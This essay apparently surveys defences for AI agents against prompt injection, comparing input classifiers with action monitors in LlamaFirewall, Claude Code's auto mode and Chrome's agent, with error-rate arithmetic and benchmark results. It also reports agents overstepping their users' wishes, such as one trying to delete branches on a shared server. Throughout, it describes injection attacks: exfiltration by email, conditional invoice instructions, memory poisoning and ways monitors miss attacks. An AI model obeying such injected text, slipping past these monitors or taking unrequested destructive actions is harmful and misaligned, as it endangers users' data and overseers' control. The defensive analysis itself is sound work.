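Many requests don't give a monitor a clear standard for judging an agent's actions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to respond to the emails that came in overnight, and one of them misleads the agent into looking for bank statements and sending them to the attacker. This can look like normal email handling, since a mortgage lender might well ask for bank statements. The monitor would have to decide whether this sender should get them, and the user's request contains no information about that.

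In an example from Chang and colleagues, a document contains an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarise the document should only mention this instruction, but an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions can legitimately follow it. "Deal with this document for me" could mean either, so a strict monitor will block work the user wanted, and a lenient one will let an attacker's instruction through as part of the task.

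OpenAI's advice to avoid broad requests also helps the monitor, since a specific request gives it something definite to compare the agent's actions with. But people use agents partly to avoid spelling everything out, so an agent that needs an exact list of permitted actions is not very useful.

The better reply is to ask the user when the question comes up. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain consequential steps, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The user may not have thought about bank statements when making the request, but can easily answer a question about sending them to a named address. This leaves the decision to the only person who knows what the request meant. It fails if the agent asks so often that the user stops reading the questions, or if the attacker's email would have fooled the user too.

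This objection does little to favour input classifiers. AlignSentinel, for instance, compares an input with the user's request, so a vague request weakens its comparison in the same way.

### Which harms a late signal can still prevent

Even a correct alarm may come too late. The table compares four points at which software could check the email assistant.

| When the check runs | What it can still prevent | What it cannot prevent or know |
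|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant reads the emails | Any effect on its answer or actions | Whether this assistant would have obeyed |
| Before each tool call | Sending, paying, deleting | Errors in the written answer |
| Before the user sees the reply | A misleading or leaky answer | Actions that have already run |
| Afterwards, from the logs | Further attempts and continuing damage | An email that has already gone |

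Internal-state detectors mostly fit between the first two rows. The third row assumes that the software holds the reply back. Many assistants display words as they generate them, so the user may read a false statement before any monitor has judged it.

The value of a late check depends on whether somebody can undo the harm. If an agent changes a password, the user can change it again if the alarm comes before anyone uses the new one, but nobody can recall a forwarded mailbox. The objection therefore applies most strongly to monitors that review finished runs, and only weakly to an action check. However, later checks can use information that didn't exist earlier. For example, somebody may have noticed by the following week that the deadline in the summary was wrong.

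Some designs put the check at the last moment when it can still prevent the harm. OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism is designed to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and prompts the agent to find another way. It doesn't need to establish whether anyone manipulated the model. It doesn't prevent a deleted file or a false deadline, because neither involves sending information to a third party.

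An attack can also stay inactive until a condition is met. Chang and colleagues describe an injected instruction in an invoice that applies only if the user asks the agent to pay it. When the user asks for a summary, the agent behaves normally because the condition isn't met. Tests that replace the user's request with another task, as MELON and known-answer detection do, can miss the instruction for the same reason. If the user later asks the agent to pay, the instruction takes effect even though the invoice passed the test.

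Memory can extend the delay across sessions. Chang and colleagues cite an attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot that planted a malicious rule in the assistant's long-term memory. In a later session, the assistant can treat such a rule as trusted guidance, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger's document. A monitor can handle much of this by checking every action when it comes up, however long ago the text arrived, and by requiring the user's authority for any write to memory. It would have to record where each memory came from.

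### What an input classifier would catch

An input classifier has an advantage against extra tasks, covert actions and delayed instructions. All three need an instruction somewhere in the text, and the classifier can flag it whether or not the agent obeys it, mentions it or waits for a condition before acting. Jia and colleagues say existing detectors typically treat any input containing an instruction as malicious, which would be enough to catch all three.

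Actual classifiers often fall short of that, particularly when the instruction sounds harmless. Biswas tested three of them on instructions with benign wording inside a larger document. ProtectAI's detector gave an average score of 0.070, and the two versions of PromptGuard 2 averaged 0.005 and 0.003, all far below the usual threshold of 0.5. ProtectAI's detector averaged 0.523 when the same kind of instruction stood alone, so the surrounding text was enough to hide it. A request to mark one email as read is this kind of instruction. The attacks that are hardest for behaviour monitors to distinguish from normal work may therefore also be hard for classifiers to detect, and a defender can't assume that one method will catch what the other misses.

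Vague requests make attacks harder to detect with either approach, unless the injected text would look suspicious whatever the user wanted. False facts get past both approaches when the text contains no instruction and the defender has no independent source. *WARD* (2026), a guard for web agents, failed on an example of this. The user wanted the first ten used city bikes in Berlin under €200, with their titles, prices and neighbourhoods. The page contained a box offering ten invented listings in exactly that format. The guard passed it, and a stricter setting would probably also have flagged helpful summaries on honest websites. An agent could have copied the box into its answer without making a suspicious tool call or departing from its task. To catch the fraud, somebody would have to open the listings and check whether the bikes exist.

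## What the two approaches cost, and how they compare on the same attacks

Most documents that an assistant reads contain no attack, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. For many operators, these are a bigger burden than the extra computing, because each one interrupts a user or takes up a reviewer's time.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 documents, and 100 of them contain an attack. A detector with a 90% detection rate catches 90. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless documents, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. If its false positive rate is 0.1% and its detection rate is the same, it flags about 100 harmless documents, and about 47% of its alarms are real.

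In general, if π is the share of documents that carry an attack, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When π is small, f matters far more than d. In the first example, a perfect detection rate would raise the share of alarms that are real from 8% to only 9%.

The formula applies to both approaches, but a behaviour monitor detects compromises, which are rarer than injections. If the assistant obeys a quarter of the injections, only 25 compromises occur. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would catch about 22 of them and raise 1,000 false alarms, so about 2% of its alarms would be real. That percentage falls as models get better at resisting injections. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about once in 200 attempts. At that rate, the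 assistant would be compromised once in every 200,000 documents, while the number of false alarms would stay the same.

An action check can avoid much of this problem by checking only calls that could do harm. Suppose 5,000 of the documents lead the assistant to propose sending, paying or deleting something, and all 25 compromises are among them. Checking only those calls would raise about 50 false alarms, and 31% of all alarms would be real. An input classifier can skip trusted sources, but it can't skip documents that lead to no action, because it runs before the assistant has proposed anything. Long tasks reduce the action check's advantage. If each harmless task includes 20 calls that need checking, and each call has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the check will interrupt about 18% of those tasks.

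The two main parts of Meta's LlamaFirewall are PromptGuard 2, which classifies inputs, and AlignmentCheck, which audits behaviour. If one case in a thousand is an attack, only about 9% of PromptGuard 2's alarms would be real at the detection rate Meta reported. For AlignmentCheck, the share would be about 3%, because it detected 83% of attacks at a 2.5% false positive rate, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news article about the system. Meta tested both on private data, so these figures don't show which is better at finding the same attacks.

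The rate of one attack per thousand is an assumption, and there seems to be no sound public measurement of the rate in real assistants' traffic. The nearest evidence comes from public websites. SecurityWeek reports that Google's threat researchers searched saved copies of these sites for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. They found some malicious attacks, along with pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimisation and helpful guidance. Google says the work was hindered by "an overwhelming number of false positive detections", many of them in research papers, educational posts and security articles.

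*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* also studied how common injections are on web pages. But an assistant doesn't read pages at random, and a search of web pages misses injections sent by email, so an operator would have to estimate the rate from its own traffic. This takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. If one document in a thousand contained an attack, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 documents to find ten.

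### Delay, computing, privacy and upkeep

The table compares the other drawbacks of three typical detectors. Internal-state detectors have a separate column because their drawbacks differ so much from those of an action check.

| Cost | Fine-tuned input classifier | Action check by a language model | Internal-state detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Usually tens of milliseconds | Often a second or more per check | Very little if it reads the assistant's own model |
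| Extra model calls | One small model call per segment of text | At least one per action checked | None, or one if it uses a separate model |
| Access to weights | Only the classifier's own | None | Needed for the model it reads |
| Knowledge of the task | None | The user's request, and often the agent's earlier steps | None for some, the user's request for others |
| What a useful log contains | Incoming documents and scores | The request, the actions and perhaps the agent's reasoning | Scores, plus the text if somebody has to review an alarm |
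| When attacks change | New training data or patterns | Often no change, but new tests of the checker | New tests and perhaps new training data |
| When the assistant's model changes | Usually no change | New tests of the threshold | A new probe if it reads that model |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that PromptGuard 2 adds a delay of 19.3 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. The default model in OpenAI's guardrail took about 1.5 seconds per check, and AgentWatcher took about eight seconds. Known-answer detection and decoy models require no knowledge of the task, but an extra model has to read every suspect text.

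An action check's computing bill also depends on how much it reads each time. In a benchmark for monitors, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe the cost of monitoring one run as

cost = κ_in · Σₜ Rₜ + κ_out · N · Σₜ Wₜ,

where Rₜ and Wₜ are the tokens that the monitor reads and writes at check t, κ_in and κ_out are the prices per token, and N is the number of times it scores each step before averaging. Suppose a run has 40 messages of 250 tokens. A monitor that reads each message once reads 10,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole conversation at every message reads 205,000, and if the run is twice as long, it reads 810,000. Software can reduce this bill by reusing stored computation for text that hasn't changed, or by checking only some of the messages.

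Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Either approach may process private mail, but the classifier needs only the incoming text and can discard it after scoring. A useful behaviour audit needs more data; according to Meta's documentation, AlignmentCheck reads the entire record of what the agent did. To investigate an alarm a week later, the operator would have to keep much of that record, including the user's request. If another company hosts the checker, that company also receives the record.

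### LlamaFirewall with one layer or both

Meta used AgentDojo to run the same attacks against LlamaFirewall's classifier and its behaviour audit, which allows a more direct comparison. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a developer guide, reports Meta's results for attack success, and for usefulness with no guard and with the full system.

| Guard | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
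| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | Minimal loss |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | About 43–46% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck has a range because the Cloud Security Alliance's figure, a "4.3% task success reduction", is ambiguous. Task success would be 43.4% if the reduction is in percentage points and 45.6% if it is a share of the original figure. The guide attributes the last row to the whole of LlamaFirewall, which also includes a scanner for insecure code. The scanner presumably made little difference, since AgentDojo's office, banking and travel tasks involve little programming.

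The behaviour audit stopped more attacks than the classifier, but the agent completed fewer tasks with it. Adding the classifier to the audit cut the attack success rate from 2.9% to 1.75% and, if the 4.3% figure is in percentage points, lowered the task completion rate by less than one point. Adding the audit to the classifier cut the attack success rate from 7.5% to 1.75% but lowered the task completion rate by almost five percentage points.

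If the two layers missed attacks independently, the attack success rate for the pair would be

17.6% × (7.5 / 17.6) × (2.9 / 17.6) ≈ 1.2%.

With both layers, the actual attack success rate was 1.75%, which suggests that they tend to miss some of the same attacks. AlignmentCheck stopped 84% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 77% of those that PromptGuard 2 let through. The overlap is far from complete. If every attack that got past AlignmentCheck had also got past PromptGuard 2, the combined rate would have been 2.9%, the same as with AlignmentCheck alone.

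Some overlap is surprising because Meta designed the layers for partly different attacks, which could have made the pair perform better than two independent detectors. The overlap may occur because an injection that reads like part of the user's task is hard for both layers to detect, as it contains no suspicious wording for the classifier to flag and no obvious change of goal for the audit to notice.

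The difference could also be due to chance. The gap between 1.2% and 1.75% would be about five successes in 1,000 attacks, which is too few to establish much. In 10,000 attacks it would be about fifty, which would be hard to explain by chance.

The gap between the classifier and the audit also depends on how Meta set up the classifier. In another comparison on AgentDojo, *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports an attack success rate of 3.3% with PromptGuard 2, close to AlignmentCheck's result, and 13.7% with ProtectAI's detector. A stricter threshold might explain PromptGuard 2's lower rate, though it would probably also mean fewer completed tasks. Meta's figures are therefore better evidence for using both layers than for how much better one is than the other.

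### Checking before or after the answer

PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck differ in size, training and knowledge of the task, so LlamaFirewall's results can't show how much it matters when the check happens. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) holds more of these factors constant. Its two monitors use the same model as the assistant and read the same conversation. While the assistant drafts its answer, the input monitor checks whether the latest message conflicts with a more trusted instruction. If it finds a conflict, the software discards the draft and adds a warning, and the assistant starts again. The response check examines the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if it breaks a more trusted instruction.

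This input monitor receives the developer's instructions and the user's request, so it has information that PromptGuard 2 lacks. The comparison is between checking an input in context and checking the response to it.

The table gives results for Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Ranges cover all three models, and the delay is for Gemma on harmless requests. "Rule-following" conflicts are about things like format and length. "Safety" conflicts involve attempts to extract or override protected instructions.

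| Measure | Input monitor | Response check |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in median delay | 17% | 48% |
| Rule-following conflicts detected | 98–100% | 89–98% |
| Safety conflicts detected | 79–96% | 74–94% |
| Unnecessary warnings, rule-following | 0.2–12.2% | 0–13.9% |
| Unnecessary warnings, safety | 0.1–0.4% | 0–20.8% |
| Reduction in adaptive attacks' success, Gemma | 56% | 49% |
| Reduction in adaptive attacks' success, GPT-5.3 | 45% | 30% |

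The detection and warning rows understate what the response check can do, because they count its answer to a separate question, whether the user's message contained a conflict, rather than its verdict on the draft. They are a fair measure of how well each monitor detects whether an attack is present. They also show how much the choice of model matters, since nearly all the worst false alarm rates come from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

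Against non-adaptive attacks, the response check was the stronger monitor for rule-following. It reduced the share of responses that broke the more trusted instruction by 81% to 99%. It can catch a mistake that the input monitor doesn't check for, where a model's reasoning is correct about what to do but its response does something else. In one case, a model's reasoning included that it must not reveal a secret access code, but when the user asked it to rewrite its instructions as pseudocode, it did so and included the access code.

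The adaptive attacks reversed the order of the two approaches. Kariyappa and Suh checked which monitor had raised an alarm on the attacks that still succeeded. The input monitor had flagged almost all of them, so the assistant received a warning and broke the rule anyway. The response check had flagged far fewer, which means it often mistook bad answers for good ones. An operator could stop many of the attacks that succeed despite a warning by blocking flagged requests, but this would also block every harmless request flagged by mistake. Catching the bad answers that the response check misses would require a better judge. The adaptive test used only 160 examples per model, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the difference between the two kinds of failure.

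On AgentDojo, both monitors cut the attack success rate on Gemma from 3.69% to zero, with no loss of usefulness under attack. On GPT-5.3, the input monitor cut the rate from 0.53% to zero, and the response check cut it to 0.42%. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, even without a monitor. Because these models had much lower attack success rates to begin with than the agents in LlamaFirewall's test, the monitors had less room to improve them, and the differences are too small to show which monitor is better.

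The input monitor added little to the measured delay because no conflict interrupted the main answer. After an alarm, the delay is longer because the assistant has to start again. The median wait was already 46.8 seconds without a monitor, on a heavily loaded server, and the response check raised it to 69.4 seconds. That might be tolerable for an agent working in the background, but it is a long time for somebody waiting for a chatbot to reply.

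### Asking about the content or the action

Kariyappa and Suh changed what a monitor examined, and Pramod and colleagues also changed the question they asked it. Their October 2026 benchmark contains about 6,200 agent transcripts. Some involve prompt injection and others *decomposition attacks*, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent.

For injections, the researchers took recorded AgentDojo runs in which the agent had just received an attack and had a Gemma model write the rest of each run. In 1,881 of the resulting transcripts, the agent carries out the injected task. In 947, it refuses and completes the user's task, which the researchers count as harmless. Two monitors, both using the same Gemma model, read each conversation as it developed. One rated how malicious the tasks in the conversation were, and the other rated the agent's latest action.

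| What the monitor rated | AUROC, decomposition | AUROC, injection |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the conversation | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| Agent's latest action | 0.952 | 0.985 |

The first monitor could recognise injections and still score 0.521, which is almost chance, because the harmless transcripts contain injections too. A monitor that finds the attack in every transcript will give similar scores to runs like case B, where the agent ignored the instruction, and case C, where it obeyed. The benchmark counts the alarms in case B as mistakes. Even at its strictest usable threshold, the first monitor flagged 63% of the runs in which the agent refused. The result is good evidence that judging content is a poor way to detect compromise, but it shows little about how well this approach detects the presence of an attack.

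The action monitor also raised its alarms in time. With a false positive rate of up to 10%, it flagged 99.7% of the compromised runs. With the threshold chosen for timing, its first alarm in 94.9% of the compromised runs came after the agent had committed to the injected task and no later than the tool call that carried it out. Software that holds each call for checking could therefore have prevented most of the harm.

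A 10% false positive rate is very high for ordinary traffic, though. With 100 attacks among 100,000 runs, the monitor would raise almost 10,000 false alarms, and only 1% of its alarms would be for actual attacks. The researchers' compromised runs may also be easier to detect than real ones. In 426 of them, the researchers told the agent to announce what it would do for the attacker before doing it. Real agents may give less warning, like the banking agent that changed a password.

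Asking a monitor about actions doesn't fully stop it from reacting to content. In another part of the benchmark, the agent refuses a decomposition attack at the first harmful step. Monitors that rated actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals on most of the models tested. They would interrupt many users whose requests the agent was about to decline anyway. These flags might help find bad actors, but they are false alarms for anyone trying to prevent harm.

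Cheaper monitors also did worse on injections. With Qwen3.5 models as the judge, the action monitor's AUROC fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion. On decomposition attacks, both kinds of monitor stayed at 0.90 or above even with the 2-billion-parameter model. An operator who wants to use a small model to reduce the cost of action checks therefore needs to test it on the kind of attack it has to catch.

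### When the attacker adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, most of them over 90% of the time. Results on fixed attack sets are therefore upper bounds on the protection either approach gives.

Later comparisons have tested both approaches against the same adaptive attacks. *ROPE* (2026) reports results on AgentDojo for attacks generated by AutoDojo, a benchmark that adapts its injections to the defence. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the PromptGuard 2 classifier reduced the attacks' success rate only from 52.5% with no defence to 49.7%.

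The results for an agent built on Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, allow a comparison with MELON, the monitor that runs the agent twice.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 47.9% | 33.0% |
| ProtectAI | 40.9% | 19.5% |
| MELON | 68.6% | 6.2% |

MELON allowed fewer attacks than either classifier and interfered less with ordinary work. This comparison is better evidence for monitoring behaviour than the fixed-attack results are, although it covers only one monitor and two fairly old classifiers. Under attack, however, the agent completed only 32.3% of its users' tasks with MELON, about the same as with the classifiers.

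*AutoDojo* (2026) also tested PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much more resistant model. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time with no defence. PIGuard reduced that to zero, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Since most real tasks involve no attack, an operator who installed PIGuard here would lose more than a third of the agent's ordinary work.

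## How deployed agents combine the two

An operator can use both approaches and choose which alarms stop the agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an input classifier only adds a warning to suspect text, and a separate action check does the blocking. The agent in Google's Chrome browser uses a similar pair, but either detector can stop an action. The case for combining them is that an input classifier can respond before the agent has read an attack, while an action check can stop an attack whose wording the classifier didn't recognise.

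### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before doing either. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these requests and paid less attention to them over time. In March 2026, Anthropic described a new option called auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

Even without an injection, an agent might do something dangerous because it misjudges how much a command will affect, or because it is overeager and goes further than the user would have approved. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. An input classifier would not have flagged this, because nobody had attacked the agent.

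In auto mode, a tool call goes through these steps:

1. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. Other calls, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a checker, which at launch was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block if in doubt.
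3. If the verdict is to block, the same model considers the call again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If the second verdict is also to block, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. Otherwise the call runs.
5. A separate probe scans whatever the tool returns. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the software adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request.

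Auto mode also suspends some permissions that users have granted in advance. A standing permission to run any Python program, for example, would let the most dangerous commands skip the checker.

If the email assistant worked this way, the probe should add a warning in cases B and C. In case B, the user would still get the summary. In case C, the assistant would obey the email despite the warning, and the checker should block the forwarding. A false alarm from the probe would do very little harm, because the assistant would still get the email.

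### What the checker doesn't read

Anthropic doesn't show the checker tool outputs or the agent's own prose, because injected text in the outputs or a persuasive excuse from the agent could mislead it. The checker rarely needs the tool outputs. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the checker can reject the agent's call without reading the file, because the user never asked for anything like that.

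The checker reads code the agent has written. If the agent puts a program in a file and then runs it, the checker evaluates what the program would do, even if the command that starts it looks harmless.

Like any checker protected in this way, it often can't tell where a value came from, such as the number of a job the user asked the agent to cancel. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against injections.

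Claude Code can also delegate part of a task to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so everything the second agent does might look authorised. The checker therefore reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the results come back, in case that agent read an injection while working. If the checker finds a problem, the first agent gets the results with a warning.

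### A quick verdict and a slower one

Anthropic tested the checker on real tool calls by its own employees, on real overeager actions, and on data-theft attempts generated for the purpose.

| Test | Quick verdict only | Both verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real overeager actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic data thefts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

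The second verdict reversed about 95% of the false blocks, but also about 11% of the correct blocks on overeager actions and 4% of those on data thefts. This is a good trade for a tool that people use all day, since an 8.5% false positive rate would interrupt them often. The second verdict also takes little compute, because the model reasons only about calls it has already flagged, and the software can reuse most of the computation from the first verdict.

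The 17% figure is about nine misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the checker treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's recorded history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session.

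In these mistakes, the checker treated an action as authorised when it was merely related to the request. Anthropic had instructed it to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, but it didn't always do so. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A better detector of malicious text wouldn't help with these errors, because the only relevant text came from the user.

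The miss rate also depends heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test with 128 scenarios, which varied how much an action could affect and how risky its surroundings were. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Some of the misses occurred because file edits and similar actions skip the checker. Only 160 of the 253 actions were of a type it reviews, and it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones among them. The scenarios were presumably much harder than ordinary work, and the agent ran on Sonnet 4.6, an older model. Still, the result suggests that the 17% miss rate does not apply to every kind of task.

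### Why a blocked agent gets another try

Even a false positive rate of 0.4% adds up over a long session. If the agent makes 200 harmless calls that need checking, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

When the checker blocks a call, auto mode gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds one, so a false alarm typically leads to only one retry. If every block ended the session, most sessions of this length would fail because of false alarms.

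Retries also give a manipulated agent more chances. If each attempt at data theft had an independent 5.7% chance of getting past the checker, the chance of at least one in three getting past would be 16%. The real figure is probably lower, because the checker is likely to classify similar attempts the same way. Auto mode also limits retries by prompting the user to decide after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the software ends the session.

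Blocks seem to be less common in ordinary use than the 200-call example suggests. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories on Anthropic's site, reports that about 10% of one team's sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. At a 0.4% false positive rate, sessions of about 26 harmless calls would produce that share from false positives alone, though some of the blocks were presumably correct. Some interviewees still approve certain actions by hand. One Gusto engineer checks every call that affects production systems, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

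### Auto mode as the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic argues that the fair comparison for auto mode is with how users actually behave, and that users were by then approving 97% of requests.

A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had rejected. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had none of their own work at stake, so they may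 have been less careful than real users. But the gap is so large that auto mode would probably still catch more dangerous commands than most people who approve commands one after another.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

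Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the attacks that the checker missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checker more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The checker had lacked context because Anthropic withholds tool outputs from it, and the added facts restore some of that context without showing it everything the agent has read.

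The best evidence on prompt injection comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). In the coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and the only safeguard was the probe on tool outputs. In the browser tests, attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and auto mode supplied both the probe and the checker. The table shows attack success rates with the models' reasoning turned on.

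| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, probe | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 29.7% | 0% |

The probe alone cut the attack success rate by about 70% on three of the models but barely changed it on Mythos 5. The probe helps only if it recognises the attack and the agent acts on its warning. In the browser tests, auto mode cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from about 406 to one. This is strong evidence for using both layers, although it doesn't show how much each contributed.

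Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. The design does help, because text that gets past the probe never reaches the checker directly. But the layers could still miss some of the same attacks, as LlamaFirewall's two layers seem to have done. For example, the probe could miss an injected instruction that is close to the user's task, and the checker could then classify the resulting action as authorised.

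Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 new injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate against Claude models without safeguards was only 0.09%, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. The test is more informative about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.8% of the time in a mode called Auto-review. The attacks had been developed against an earlier Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

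*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 26 August 2026) reported attack success rates of 60% to 80% against Opus 5 in auto mode, in a small sample. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that the zero success rate Trajectory Labs found across those 72 scenarios applies to an attacker who targets auto mode.

### Chrome's critic and page classifier

Chrome's agent browses websites for the user, often while logged in to the user's accounts. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a planning model that reads web pages and proposes each action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only metadata about the action and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. An input classifier also checks every page the agent sees for injections.

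| Design choice | Claude Code's auto mode | Chrome's agent |
|---|---|---|
| When the input classifier runs | Before the agent reads a tool's output | While the planning model is working |
| What an input alarm does | Adds a warning | Prevents actions based on the flagged content |
| What the action check reads | The user's messages and full tool calls | Metadata about the proposed action |
| Which actions it checks | Those outside a list of safer ones | Each proposed action |
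| What happens after a block | The agent retries, up to a limit | The planner tries again, and can return control to the user after repeated failures |

Chrome's classifier should add little delay because it runs at the same time as the planning model. The planner may already have read the attack when the classifier flags it, but the software can still prevent the action. This makes the alarm more effective than a warning, which the agent may ignore. In Kariyappa and Suh's tests, for instance, the input monitor had already flagged most of the adaptive attacks that succeeded. However, a false alarm in Chrome can stop legitimate work, while in Claude Code it only adds a few unnecessary words to what the agent reads.

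The critic's narrower input also suits a browser better than a programming tool. A shell command's effect can depend on a small detail, so Claude Code's checker has to read the whole command. Clicking a button to add a shirt to a basket is easier to describe in metadata. But without a message's contents, the critic can't easily detect whether the message leaks something. Chrome's agent is also supposed to ask the user before it sends a message, completes a purchase or takes another consequential step.

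Parker gives no error rates for either detector, so nobody can tell from this account whether Chrome's choices work better than Claude Code's.

Chrome also restricts which websites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function that never reads untrusted content decides which sites are relevant. In the full design, the agent can only read some of these sites, but can also click and type on others. If a user wants to buy ingredients for a recipe, the agent might be able to read the recipe site and use the supermarket's site, but not open the bank's. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent can both read and act. A restriction like this still works if the classifier and the critic both miss an attack, because the manipulated agent can't reach the bank's site.

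### Limiting what a manipulated agent can do

OpenAI makes this kind of restriction central to its defences. It thinks filters often miss well-developed injections, so a system should be designed on the assumption that some will succeed. It compares agents to a company's customer service staff, some of whom will believe customers who lie to get a refund. The company trains its staff to spot lies, but it also uses software to limit how much they can refund, which protects the company even when an employee is completely fooled.

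OpenAI uses *source-sink analysis*, a method from software security, to decide where limits are needed. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email or a web page. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. An attack needs both. For the email assistant, the inbox is a source and the tool that sends mail is a sink. If the user wants only a summary, the developer can remove the sending tool for that task, and the instruction in case C then can't make the assistant send out the mailbox. If the assistant needs the tool, the developer can put a check between the source and the sink.

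OpenAI's Safe Url is a check of this kind. Loading a web page sends its address to whoever runs the site, and that address can contain private information. A manipulated assistant could therefore leak data just by opening a link or loading an image, with nothing unusual in its reply. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes how its author reported the problem to OpenAI in early 2023, and to Microsoft, which fixed it in Bing Chat that May by generally preventing the chatbot from loading images.

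OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the newer check works:

1. A web crawler with no access to anyone's conversations builds an index of public addresses.
2. Before the assistant loads an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the assistant can load it.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the assistant to try a different site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

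An address that the crawler found independently is much less likely to contain one user's secrets. The software therefore doesn't have to determine whether the page is malicious, whether the assistant has followed injected instructions or what the user's request implied.

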